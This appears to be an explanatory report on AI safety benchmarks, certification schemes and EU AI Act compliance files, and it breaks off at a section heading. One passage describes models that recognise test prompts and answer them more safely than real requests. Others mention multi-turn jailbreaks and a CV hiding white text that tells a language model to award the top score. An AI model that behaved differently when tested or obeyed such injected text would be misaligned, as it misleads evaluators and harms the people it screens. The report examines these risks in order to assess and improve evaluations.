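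A system can also get a good grade by refusing too much. AILuminate contains no harmless requests, so a chatbot that answered nothing would do very well. MLCommons accepts that this is possible but believes such a system would be an outlier. The more likely problem is a chatbot that refuses legitimate questions about medicines or crime. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index that scores both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, partly in response to the trade-off between caution and usefulness.

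### One prompt at a time

AILuminate does not test how a system responds when a user rephrases a refused request or works towards it over several messages. MLCommons names this as a limitation and has left longer conversations to future versions.

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks over several messages. The success rates differed by 55.25 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and by 34.74 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A single-message score can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety in longer conversations, and a buyer cannot correct it with a fixed safety margin. For a chatbot that holds long conversations with distressed people, a grade of Good for suicide and self-harm leaves the main risk untested.

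### Safety scores and general capability

Cisco also cites meta-analyses in which many safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with general capability than with safety. If a score mainly tracks capability, each new generation of models will appear safer even if its safeguards have not improved.

AILuminate's English grades show no obvious pattern of this kind. The 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both got a Good, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got the same grade as the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But fifteen systems and five coarse grades are too few to tell whether the pattern exists, and size is only a rough proxy for capability.

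Low capability can also make a system look safe. In an MLCommons pilot with images, some open models gave harmless answers because they had misunderstood the request, which Ghosh and colleagues call "safe by accident". Such a system might become less safe as its understanding improves. The benchmark also counts every violation equally. A vague answer about explosives and a working recipe each add one failure, although a more capable model is more likely to produce the recipe. Ghosh and colleagues list grading violations by severity as a possible improvement.

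### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this ability is growing. Suppose a chatbot would give violating answers to 20 percent of real requests, but recognises nine out of ten benchmark prompts as test items and answers all of those safely. Its measured rate would be 2 percent. Against a reference rate of 15.4 percent, it would earn Very Good instead of Good. Adding more prompts would not expose the error, because it would only make the estimate of the chatbot's behaviour under test more precise.

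The effect on AILuminate is unknown. It may be small for blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb, which a well-trained model should refuse in any setting. It could be larger for ambiguous requests, where a model that detects signs of a test may respond more cautiously than usual.

The seven limitations that Ghosh and colleagues list do not include evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. MLCommons forbids vendors from advertising a result for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those of the tested version. This rule does not cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because none of those components change.

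More realistic prompts would make recognition harder. Ghosh and colleagues explain that privacy makes it almost impossible to use real conversations. MLCommons relied on 15 volunteers, who each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. An appendix to the paper lists ways in which a benchmark can fail and the remedies that MLCommons adopted or rejected. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) later developed this list into a method for scoring benchmarks. One remedy MLCommons had not adopted was to compare its test prompts with prompts from a system in real use and publish the differences.

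## Certificates for organisations and AI agents: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, whereas an AILuminate grade describes only a chatbot's answers. An organisation that meets the requirements can get a certificate from an outside body. AIUC-1 is a newer, private scheme for AI agents that combines an audit of the firm's controls with simulated attacks on the agent.

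A vendor may advertise both certificates to buyers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes one that holds both, along with a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls over its customers' data.

### Managing AI under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO defines an AI management system, in a passage quoted by the compliance software vendor Hyperproof, as the elements of an organisation that set policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. The standard therefore suits both the telephone company with the billing chatbot and the supplier of its model. It does not set a maximum failure rate for any AI system, so a firm with a mediocre chatbot can earn the certificate if it knows the chatbot's weaknesses, has decided what to do about them and can show that it kept to its decisions.

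Any organisation that wants a certificate must meet the main clauses, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. For the first requirement, context and scope, the firm identifies the external and internal issues that affect its use of AI, then decides which parts of the business the management system covers. The telephone company could limit its scope to the billing chatbot and leave out the model that decides which customers must pay a deposit. This is legitimate, but the auditor's findings would then apply only to the chatbot.

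Within the scope, the firm sets criteria for judging risks, assesses the risks and decides how to treat each one. It also has to carry out an impact assessment, which considers the people the system affects. The two assessments can differ. If the chatbot wrongly told customers that they owed nothing, the firm would record a modest financial risk, because it could correct the bills a month later. But the impact could be serious for a customer who relied on the answer and lost her phone line for non-payment.

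The standard's Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. According to the index entry *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, the objectives cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. A firm does not have to adopt all 38 controls, but it must justify including or excluding each one in a statement of applicability, as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex.

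The telephone company trains no models, so it could reasonably exclude a control on acquiring training data. But it could hardly justify leaving out the controls on third parties, because its whole service depends on a rented model. An auditor can challenge a weak justification for an exclusion, but two certified firms may still have rather different sets of controls. A buyer who wants to know which controls a supplier has adopted needs the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

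Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the other records a firm should expect to keep, including the AI policy, the risk treatment plan, impact assessments, proof of staff competence, event logs, internal audit reports and the results of management reviews. These records are most of what an auditor will look at.

### From the first document review to the certificate

The audit has two stages. According to the training guide *Module 5*, the auditor spends most of stage 1 checking that documents are complete, approved, up to date and consistent with one another. The auditor also conducts a few interviews to help establish whether the firm has put its policies into practice, then reports what needs attention and plans which records to sample in stage 2.

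In stage 2, the auditor compares the documents with what staff do. Suppose the telephone company changed its chatbot 40 times last year. The auditor might pick five changes, ask for the risk assessment, test results and sign-off for each, and interview the manager who approved them. The auditor can do some of this by video call and screen sharing.

Sampling keeps the cost down but misses things. If four of the 40 changes went live without approval, the chance that a random sample of five contains none of them is

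(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57

A stage 2 audit is much better at detecting a missing process than one that fails occasionally. The auditor would overlook an occasional failure more often than not, but would almost certainly notice a practice that the firm ignores most of the time.

The auditor records a nonconformity when the firm does not meet a requirement. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, separates major nonconformities, which affect the system's ability to achieve its intended results, from minor ones. One missing signature would probably be minor, while having tested none of the 40 changes would be major. The certifier must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity before granting the certificate, but it may accept a plan for correcting a minor one. A newly certified firm may therefore still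 have minor nonconformities that it has not corrected, and a buyer can ask for a list of them.

Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to certify. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a full recertification at the end. Surveillance audits cover less than the first audit. If the telephone company's supplier replaces the model a month after one of them, an auditor may not have a chance to notice for another eleven months, and then only if the change falls into the sample.

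### Rules for the certifiers

For its first year and a half, ISO/IEC 42001 had no companion standard for the bodies that certify against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this is a new certification market whose staff need specific competence criteria. An auditor experienced in information security may not know what counts as a reasonable test of a language model.

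The ISO (2025) standard covers the certifier's conflicts of interest, the technical competence of its staff and how they demonstrate it, outside experts, remote audits and the sampling of firms with several sites. It also covers complaints and suspending, withdrawing or reducing the scope of a certificate. One annex is a template for the certificate.

Another annex, on audit time, is normative, meaning that certifiers have to follow it. Certifiers compete partly on price, and the easiest way to lower it is to spend fewer days on the audit and sample fewer records. A common rule on audit time limits this.

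Accreditation bodies, which assess the certifiers, can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). But a three-year certificate issued in early 2025 runs until early 2028, even though its first audit took place before these rules existed.

### AIUC-1: a certificate for a single agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025. Its founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey, the Center for AI Safety and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard and revises it quarterly. The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC attached this release to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

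| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another; stop leaks of passwords |
| Security | 10 | Detect hostile inputs; keep the agent within its permissions |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers; test before launch |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Assign approval of changes; plan for failures; keep logs |
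| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls a firm should have and others it may have. AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The firm shows an auditor the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on its spending and the records of its tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a firm can leave it out. A separate test then checks whether the agent can be made to take forbidden actions. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the auditor could check that the firm had a process for testing refunds without anyone attacking the agent.

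AIUC also treats some whole requirements as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review, letting users pause or stop the system, and running a quality management system. A buyer of an agent that can move money would probably want the first two, but cannot tell from the word "certified" alone whether the vendor selected them.

The standard is weakest on catastrophic misuse. Its requirement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lists only one control that a firm should have, a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model. Blocking and monitoring such misuse are optional. A certified firm mostly passes on another company's evidence, so the certificate adds little independent checking of this risk.

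### What the tests cover

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing. They cover hostile inputs such as jailbreaks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other outputs that the firm has defined as high-risk for its agent, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and tool calls. Each test must take place at least every three months. The certificate itself is valid for 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the maker of a certified customer service agent.

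Quarterly tests shorten but don't eliminate the period in which a change can go unnoticed, so AIUC also requires firms to name the changes that need approval, such as a new model or the removal of a safeguard. It suggests treating a 10 percent shift in test performance, up or down, as a sign that a change is material.

Neither the requirements nor the listed controls set a maximum failure rate. For hostile inputs, the standard expects the firm to assign an owner and a deadline to each problem that testers find, so a certified agent may well have failed some tests, with repairs to follow. This is less strict than the claim made in a podcast with an AIUC co-founder, whose notes appear in Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, that an agent either passes thousands of attacks or it doesn't. A buyer should ask for the acceptance criteria, the number of failures of each kind and the retest results.

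Even a large number of tests can also miss failures. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agents had undergone more than 900 technical tests in areas including hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. If 900 tests were divided evenly among four categories and the agent passed them all, the same calculation as for AILuminate would give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.3 percent on the failure rate in each category, based on 225 tests. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 conversations a year could fail in about 1,300 of them, even if every conversation resembled the tests.

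### The first certified firms and the insurance link

The AIUC-1 process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, according to Schellman, the first audit firm to offer AIUC-1 audits. AIUC looks for gaps in the organisation's controls, helps to close them and tests the agent. An external auditor then examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says this evidence includes production code, configuration and logs, so the auditor sees more than policies.

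According to the wiki entry *AIUC-1*, the early certificates went to the automation software company UiPath, the voice company ElevenLabs, and Intercom, for its customer service agent Fin. The entry also lists ElevenLabs as a technical contributor to the standard, so one of the first companies to pass the test had helped design it. Buyers should know about this overlap, although standards bodies routinely invite industry experts, and companies that build agents know how agents fail.

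In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the much larger American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) covers their joint offering, which combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Many corporate buyers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the partnership could make AIUC-1 a common request too.

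The company's name refers to insurance, and the scheme is linked to cover through the Lloyd's of London market. According to the podcast notes, this gives the tester a financial stake, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has approved causes damage. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that an underwriter has to put a price on jailbreaks and data leaks, and that the resulting contract has exclusions a buyer can read. Neely also reports that AIUC has raised $40 million.

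The argument holds for an insurer that pays claims out of its own money. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes AIUC's insurance income as commission on a partner carrier's business. A firm that earns commission gains from each policy sold, while the carrier bears the losses. AIUC would still suffer if the agents it certified failed often, since the carrier could raise prices or leave, but that pressure is slower and weaker than that of having to pay claims itself.

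### How to read a certificate

A buyer should compare the certificate with the contract line by line. The legal entity on the certificate should be the company that will supply the product, and the scope should name the product or the activity that produces it. The buyer also needs the statement of applicability for ISO/IEC 42001, to see which controls the company left out, and the list of optional requirements the company selected for AIUC-1. The certificate should be current and show the date of the last audit or test. A suspended certificate looks the same on paper as a valid one, so the buyer should also confirm its status with the issuing body.

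Consider an invented supplier, Norvane, which offers the telephone company a voice agent that takes payments. Its salesperson attaches an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| | On the certificate | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Norvane Software GmbH, Munich | Norvane Payments Ltd, Dublin |
| Product | Text assistant for customer questions | Voice agent that takes card payments |
| Exclusions | Products of companies acquired after 2024 | Norvane bought the voice agent's developer in 2026 |
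| Dates | 10 June 2025 to 9 June 2028 | Contract starts in January 2027 |

Norvane's certificate is genuine and in date, but it does not cover the voice agent. No auditor has looked at the Dublin company, its staff or its tests. Before signing, the telephone company could ask Norvane to extend the certificate's scope to the voice agent. If the telephone company cannot wait, it has to obtain the voice agent's test results and change records directly, and treat the certificate as slight evidence that the wider group is used to keeping records.

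KPMG's certificate, for example, has a narrow scope. CFO Dive reports that it covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's own professionals to collect their expertise. A client whose tax return passes through a different KPMG tool cannot rely on that certificate. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risks.

Even a certificate for the right product does not cover how the buyer sets it up, such as the permissions the telephone company gives the voice agent. AIUC wrote to the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has properly configured and controlled a particular use.

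### The missing evidence on incidents

In its submission, AIUC argues for more outside assurance but cites no study of whether firms that hold either certificate have fewer incidents, which would be the most useful thing to know about both. It also warns that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. ISO/IEC 42001 rests on the assumption that good processes lead to safer products, which Kim and colleagues made explicit for their own review method.

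Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified firms would not establish whether certification reduces incidents. Careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, and they might have had fewer incidents without one. They are also more likely to keep logs and notice failures, which would raise their recorded counts. A better study would follow the same agents before and after certification, or compare firms that applied at the same time but were at different points in the queue.

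Insurers may be the first to have the data to test whether certification reduces claims. If one carrier covers both certified and uncertified agents, it can compare claims per agent, adjusting for what the agents do and how many customers they serve. Published results would be better evidence about AIUC-1 than any number of simulated attacks.

### When the audited firm pays

Under both schemes, the firm that wants the certificate pays for the assessment, and the auditor knows that a client who fails may go elsewhere next time. This can influence even an honest auditor, who makes many small judgments, such as whether a nonconformity is major, and can resolve each doubt in the client's favour.

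A two-year field experiment on pollution audits provides good evidence that payment affects results. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Bias in an AI audit could be harder to detect, because the quality of a management system is harder to measure than emissions.

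The certification industry's response is accreditation, in which a national body examines a certifier's procedures and staff and observes some of its audits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* cites accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. A certifier that approves clients without proper checks risks losing its accreditation and with it most of its business, which should outweigh the fee from any one client. Certifiers also keep advice and certification separate. BSI states that it will not provide both to the same client where a conflict of interest may arise.

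Accreditation reduces the problem without removing it. The client still chooses the certifier and can look for a lenient one among those accredited. The accreditation body sees only a fraction of the audits and gets part of its income from the certifiers it supervises. Still, the certificate has passed through two organisations with separate reasons to be careful, whereas in AIUC-1 one company has most of the roles.

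| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Approves the auditors | National accreditation bodies | The scheme's own accreditation |
| Helps the firm to close gaps | The firm's staff or a consultant | AIUC |
| Attacks the AI system | No outside test required | AIUC |
| Audits the controls | Certification body | External audit firm |
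| Issues the certificate | Certification body | AIUC |

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and recommends that assessors disclose their conflicts of interest. The external auditor is a real check on the parts it examines. But AIUC helps clients repair their agents and then tests the repairs, an arrangement that BSI's rule is meant to prevent. The practical advantage of combining these roles is that the people who find a weakness can explain how to fix it. A buyer who wants more independence could ask for a test by a firm that neither advised the vendor nor earns money from the vendor's insurance.

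Audit firms also have a stake in who audits the AI auditors. Desai (2026) raises this question in *Schellman CEO*, and Schellman sells accredited assurance services of the kind she discusses. It audits under both schemes and was the first body that ANAB accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

Buyers can pay for an audit themselves instead of leaving the supplier to pay for it. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks discusses pooled audits, in which several customers share the cost of examining one supplier. The auditor then answers to firms that would be harmed by a failure, although the supplier still has to give it access.

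## The EU technical file for high-risk AI systems

Firms will soon need a technical file to sell certain AI systems in the EU, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates are voluntary. Under the AI Act (European Union, 2024), which is directly binding in all member states, the provider of a high-risk system must meet a list of requirements and compile a file showing that it has done so. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name.

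Suppose the telephone company also wants software that ranks applicants for jobs in its call centres. It buys the software from Orvessa, an invented firm with annual sales of €8 million, which rents a language model and builds its own scoring method around it. Under the Act, Orvessa is the provider and the telephone company is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

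### Why the ranking tool is high-risk

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I of the Act, such as lifts. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and monitoring students in exams. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that ranks job candidates. Recruiters can override its scores, but the scores are a primary input to their decision, and the tool could rank applicants of one sex or applicants with disabilities lower.

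A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Orvessa could use this exemption to sell software that schedules interviews or sorts CVs into a searchable database, if it documented its reasoning and registered the system. The ranking tool cannot qualify because it profiles people, which always rules out the exemption. Giving a recruiter the final say would not exempt the tool either. *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

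Those guidelines date from May 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

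The telephone company could also become a provider by accident. If its recruiters set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the company would be giving it a high-risk purpose and would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original supplier would then have to share documentation and technical access unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so suppliers have a reason to put this restriction in their terms.

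### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, standards, guidance and national authorities were all late.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which first proposed the delay, would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final law has only the fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if firms still have no standards to follow.

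The Act makes a generous exception for older systems. If Orvessa lawfully sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without a technical file until it significantly changes the design. In 2029 it could still sell a new licence for a ranking tool that no one has ever assessed under the Act. The exception is less valuable for software than for machines because software firms redesign their products often, but it rewards firms for launching early and postponing improvements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

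### What the provider has to do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system, and Article 17 covers the way the provider runs its business.

**Risk management (Article 9).** Orvessa has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and do so again throughout the tool's life. For example, the tool might rank women lower because it learned from companies that mostly hired men. Orvessa also has to consider misuse it can reasonably expect, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below twentieth place without reading their applications. It should design out risks where technically feasible, control those that remain and inform deployers about them. Before the sale, it has to test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (Article 9, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX). The Act leaves Orvessa to set those thresholds.

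**Data (Article 10).** Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Orvessa must also look for biases in the data. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, it may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law normally prevents firms from processing. An exception, now in Article 4a, allows this when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Orvessa must then restrict access to the data on ethnic origin and delete it after correcting the bias.

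Article 11 requires Orvessa to prepare the technical file before the tool goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically. Useful entries would include the version, each applicant's score and any change a recruiter made to the order. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so if an applicant complains after eight months, the record of her ranking may no longer exist.

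**Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14).** Orvessa must tell the telephone company how accurate the tool is, where it fails and how to interpret its results. It must also design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The telephone company has to assign competent people to oversee it. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review 3,000 applications may still never override the tool, and the log of overrides would show whether anyone did.

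Article 15 requires the tool to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its instructions must declare its accuracy. One likely attack is indirect prompt injection, where an applicant could add a line in white text to her CV that tells the language model to give her the top score.

**Quality management (Article 17).** Orvessa needs written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, changes, incidents and staff responsibilities. These cover some of the same subjects as ISO/IEC 42001, but their purpose is narrower, which is to keep a particular product compliant with the Act. Smaller firms can have less extensive procedures.

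Orvessa cannot do all of this alone, since it did not train the language model. The ETSI standard only recommends that a model supplier pass on its documentation, but Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement in which Orvessa and its supplier specify the information, technical access and help that Orvessa needs. Since the 2026 changes, a breach can lead to a fine. The supplier also has its own duties, which the EU code for general-purpose models describes in detail.

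### The nine items in the file

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page contains the official list of what a technical file must include.

| Item | Required contents | In Orvessa's file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, links to other software, user interface, instructions | The jobs and countries the tool is for; its connection to the employer's applicant database |
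| 2. Design and development | Outside components, design choices, architecture, data, oversight, planned changes, signed test reports, security | The rented model and its version; the source of the CVs; tests with hidden text |
| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Results for women and men; weaker performance on unusual careers |
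| 4. Metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | Why the share of suitable applicants near the top matters most |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the Article 9 process | Risks, measures, owners and remaining risks |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life | A switch to a new language model |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied or, without them, the solutions adopted | Orvessa's own method for testing bias |
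| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration for version 3.2 |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The system for evaluating performance in use, with a plan | Quarterly checks of rankings at customers' sites |

Annex IV prescribes the subjects but not the quality of the answers. An entry for the first item might read:

> Orvessa Rank 3.2 sorts applications for call-centre jobs in Ireland and Germany by how well they match the skills in the job advertisement. Recruiters decide whom to interview. Employers must not use the tool for management jobs or to reject applicants automatically. Version 3.2 replaces version 3.1 and adds German-language CVs.

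The rest of the file depends on this paragraph, because the Act requires accuracy, data and risks to be assessed in relation to the intended purpose. If the telephone company used the tool to hire managers, none of Orvessa's test results would apply.

For item 3, Orvessa might write:

> On 14 September 2027, Orvessa tested version 3.2 on 4,000 past applications. Two recruiters had independently judged 400 of the applicants suitable. The tool placed 168 of the 200 suitable men (84 percent) and 156 of the 200 suitable women (78 percent) in the top fifth. The gap of 6 percentage points is within the limit of 8 that Orvessa had set on 1 June.

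The tool passes with a gap of 6 points. But with only 200 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about 7.7 points either way. The true gap could be nearly 14 points, or there could be none. Orvessa would need about four times as many suitable applicants to halve that margin. A good file would include this calculation, and an authority should ask for it if the file says only that the tool passed.

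Item 4 calls for an explanation of the measure:

> Recruiters rarely read past the top fifth of the ranking, so Orvessa measures how many suitable applicants reach it. Overall accuracy would be misleading because only one applicant in ten was suitable, and a tool that rejected everyone would be 90 percent accurate.

This is a sensible choice, though it takes the two recruiters' judgement as the truth. If they undervalued women who had taken a career break, the tool could copy their mistake and still score well.

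Smaller firms may give the same information in a simpler form. The 2026 amendment, included on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, requires the Commission to create a simplified template and outside assessors to accept it.

### From the file to the CE mark

Orvessa must next carry out a conformity assessment. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes internal control, a first-party assessment in which no outsider takes part. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. Orvessa verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical file against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.

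Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Otherwise they must follow the stricter procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act. A notified body, which is an assessment organisation that a member state has designated, examines both the quality management system and the technical file, then continues to monitor the quality system. It can demand more evidence or run its own tests. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for those products.

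Once Orvessa is satisfied, a responsible person signs the EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and states that it complies with the Act. By issuing the declaration, Orvessa accepts responsibility for compliance. Orvessa then adds a digital version of the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can tell from a missing number that the provider assessed itself.

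Before the launch, Orvessa also registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The public can look up the tool's purpose, a short description of how it works, the declaration and the instructions for use. Orvessa must keep the technical file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The telephone company has no general right to see the file, so a careful buyer would ask for the group results and the test limits in the contract.

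### Monitoring after the sale

Orvessa must collect data on how the tool performs at its customers' sites and compare it with the file. The file includes the plan for this monitoring, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so if the tool were proved to have systematically ranked disabled applicants lower, that could count as a serious incident.

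A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original file do not count as substantial. Orvessa could therefore describe a monthly update of its scoring method in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. If its supplier replaced the language model without warning, Orvessa would have to check whether the tool still met the requirements, and would probably have to assess it again.

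National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties for firms like Orvessa. If a developer such as OpenAI sold a ranking tool built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise the tool instead.

### Late standards and the presumption of conformity

Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" leave providers unsure how much work is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to resolve this. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations and publishes their references in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a standard listed there, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). They can still rebut this presumption with evidence, and providers may choose to comply in another way.

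In July 2026 the European Union still gave "delayed availability of standards" as a reason for moving the deadlines. The quality-management standard, prEN 18286, was the first AI Act standard to reach public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, opened that enquiry in October 2025. The "pr" marks a draft, and neither a draft standard nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

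Even after publication, prEN 18286 would help Orvessa only with Article 17. Following it could show that Orvessa has a procedure for testing bias, but other standards, on risk management, data and accuracy, would cover a gap of 6 points between women and men. Until those exist, item 7 of the file requires a detailed description of the provider's own solutions, so firms with no standard to follow have more to write.

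### What compliance might cost

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent, to the cost of an average €170,000 high-risk system. Checking conformity could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The supporting study, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

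For Orvessa, the set-up cost alone would be 2.4 to 4.1 percent of a year's sales. A firm with 20 high-risk products could spread the same sum across all of them, and one that already had a quality system would pay less. The difference between the two sets of figures explains why people can quote the same research to claim that compliance is cheap or that it is ruinous.

The researchers estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the time by labour costs. They could not observe firms compiling a file because the duties did not yet exist. Legislators also changed the text considerably before adopting it. The estimates are useful for comparing small and large providers but too uncertain to use for budgeting. The 2026 amendments lower the cost for small and medium-sized firms by letting many of them simplify parts of the quality system as well as the file.

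### Self-assessment without fixed thresholds

Critics object that most providers assess themselves against requirements that set no numerical limits. Orvessa chooses the measure, the limit and the test data, runs the test and signs the declaration. The tool passes under Orvessa's limit of 8 points but would fail under a competitor's limit of 5, yet both firms could comply with the Act. Orvessa must set the limit before the test, which prevents it from adjusting the limit to fit the result, but only if the file contains reliable dates.

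The usual argument against fixed thresholds is that a single accuracy figure for all the systems in Annex III would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The right measure also depends on the use. A call centre may receive 4,000 job applications, while a hospital hiring a surgeon may receive only 12, too few to measure any gap between groups. For software that detects cheating in exams, the worst error is a false accusation, so a hiring measure such as the share of suitable candidates near the top of a list would be irrelevant.

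That is a good argument against a single number for all high-risk AI, but a weaker one against numbers for a particular use. US federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978 generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A harmonised standard for recruitment software could set a similar limit, or at least specify how large a test must be.

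The reply also does not explain why the provider should be the only judge. The Act allows the European Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other uses in Annex III, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission will have little evidence of how well internal control has worked until authorities have read many files.

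For now, the main outside check comes after the sale. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a rejected applicant can complain to the authority and ask the telephone company to explain the tool's role in its decision. The maximum fine for most breaches, according to the same summary, is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two applies, which for Orvessa is €240,000. That is about what a new quality management system would cost, so the fine alone might not persuade Orvessa to build one, though an order to withdraw its main product from the market would hurt the company far more.

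## What buyers ask for: US federal purchasing rules and a vendor's evidence file

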